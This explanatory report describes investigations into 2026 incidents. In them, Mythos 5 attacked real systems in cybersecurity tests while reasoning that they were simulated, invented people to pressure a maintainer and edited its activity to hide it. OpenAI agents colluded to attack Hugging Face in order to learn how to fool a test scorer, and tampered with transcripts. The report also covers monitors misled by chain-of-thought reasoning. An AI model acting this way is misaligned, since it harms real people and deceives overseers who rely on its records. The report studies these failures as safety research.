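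The company's name did matter, because the model never backed off when the name was fictitious. Having no way to end the task seems to have mattered too. When the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target had gone. When they made the same offer after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. Trying to finish a task that it couldn't abandon may have biased its reading of the evidence.

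Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but an error in the testing software prevented it. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87 per cent of its pieces of reasoning it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

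### A second incident with Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyberattacks.

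In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It would have had the same reason to hide what it had done if it thought its opponents were simulated, so the edits don't show whether it knew it was deceiving a real person.

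AISI thought at first the task's difficulty might have contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so this can't be the whole explanation. In August, AISI said it couldn't yet be certain to what extent the agent had believed it was in a test.

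On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This agrees with AISI's count of ten, which includes one run involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), carried out for AISI, examines the run with the malicious code. The researchers stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and had the software compact it into a summary. They made up to 16 edits to the summary to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the maintainer and what was in scope.

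After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking. With all 16 edits in place, it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

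This is worse than in Anthropic's September experiment, where one plain statement that the host was real always stopped the original plan. Part of the difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic's statement was in the most recent output, whereas AISI's edits were in a long summary that also contained the model's earlier conclusions. In one run, Mythos 5 noticed that parts of the summary contradicted each other and attacked anyway. The September result therefore doesn't show that telling Mythos 5 the truth will reliably stop it.

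Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch in six of the seven models they compared, including GPT-5.6 Sol. All six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But the finding partly depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

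The simplest explanation is that the question makes a model consider something it otherwise wouldn't. Models explicitly reasoned about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without knowing more about how the developers had trained the models. In either case, a model's correct answer about harm may be weak evidence that it will take harm into account when it acts.

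They also looked at the arguments Mythos 5 gave for its conclusion. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it doesn't favour either explanation. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. Every model they tested used some of them, Mythos 5 the most, and all 15 were arguments for a simulation.

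That one-sidedness is good evidence of biased reasoning. It may look slightly more extreme than it is, because a reader who knows the maintainer was real may be less likely to notice a bad argument for the right conclusion.

Mythos 5 also stood out in Anthropic's replays. From one point in the transcript, it started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The two organisations disagree about why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think that awareness may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, which more often wrote that someone might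 be testing its conduct and then generally held back. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised simulations too often.

Such awareness makes both harmful and harmless behaviour hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of these exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence, because models sometimes say that real situations are fake too.

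AISI's findings cover only cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also reports AISI's view that a model's written reasoning alone can't show exactly why it acted as it did.

### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It found milder examples, such as a model arguing that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules, but these did not become more common as training went on. They probably would have become more common if training had consistently rewarded biased reasoning.

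Many training tasks take place in simulated environments, and Anthropic thinks this may lead its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was right about the sandbox, and this makes the habit hard to notice before the model acts the same way in the real world.

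Anthropic also now regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version on some tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. It instead released a version trained without those tasks, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them much more usable.

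It has since trained another version from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training, using more tasks of this kind. A language model scored each version's reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8. This is the best evidence that training affects the problem, because both finished versions started from the same midway copy.

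Biased reasoning doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much more dangerous than earlier models. On the same scale, most of those models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, so their reasoning was if anything more biased. Yet Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 21 and 22 per cent of runs in Anthropic's simulated exercises, about a quarter of Mythos 5's rate. Biased reasoning may have let Mythos 5 continue, while something else, perhaps greater persistence, may have made it try so hard.

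### When the reviewer believes the reasoning

Developers use language models to review transcripts for signs of misconduct, and biased reasoning in a transcript can mislead these reviewers too. Anthropic ran one such reviewer on the Mythos 5 transcript from the first set of incidents. The reviewer flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the chain of thought led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the commands and their outputs, it flagged about 50 per cent.

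Removing the reasoning doesn't always work. The same review system flagged the internal research model's attack when it could read the reasoning, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. When the system saw only the commands and outputs, it flagged nothing. It therefore makes sense to review a transcript both with and without the model's reasoning, and to look closely when the two reviews disagree.

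Some of Anthropic's other safeguards don't depend on believing the model. It says newer monitors, which look for attempts to leave the test environment and block them as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. According to The Indian Express, it also said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the incident at AISI.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to obtain a flag by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

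Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Many were looking for a way to cheat on impossible tasks that OpenAI had given them by mistake.

The order of events makes it unlikely that the agents attacked to steal the answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, and well before the attack, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. So they needed to know how to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help. Many were also already confident that their own tasks had no legitimate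 solution to steal.

The agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another indicated the same motive. The evidence is stronger than what Anthropic had in July because the agents' earlier actions also support that motive.

A group can have one purpose while its members have different reasons for joining. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the message board during the main part of the attack quickly took part. Unlike Mythos 5, which had argued that its targets weren't real, most of these agents seem to have accepted that the attack was wrong and joined anyway.

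Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results. A wish for a high individual score doesn't explain this very well. But some of these agents had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag by illegitimate means and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Recruiters used this to persuade them to take the risk. To find out how much the agents cared about helping the group, an investigator would need to look at those that still had a good chance of passing.

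Some agents also tried to alter the records that investigators depend on. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and agents had succeeded in making small alterations to about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators checked. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. They showed little interest in changing their chains of thought, and one wondered whether its thoughts were recorded.

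If agents alter the transcript of what they did, every method that starts from it may give a wrong result. For example, resampling from an altered transcript would test how the model responds to events that never happened. Investigators would need a separate record that the agents couldn't reach, such as logs kept by the systems the agents used.

Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't investigate earlier incidents in training. OpenAI didn't pay for the work. It could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

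METR, an outside organization, is also investigating the Claude incidents under an agreement with Anthropic that lasts an initial eight weeks and that the two can extend. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. It also covers the early version of Opus 4.6 that tried eight times to abandon its task. Separately, AISI is giving METR the transcripts from AISI's own incident.
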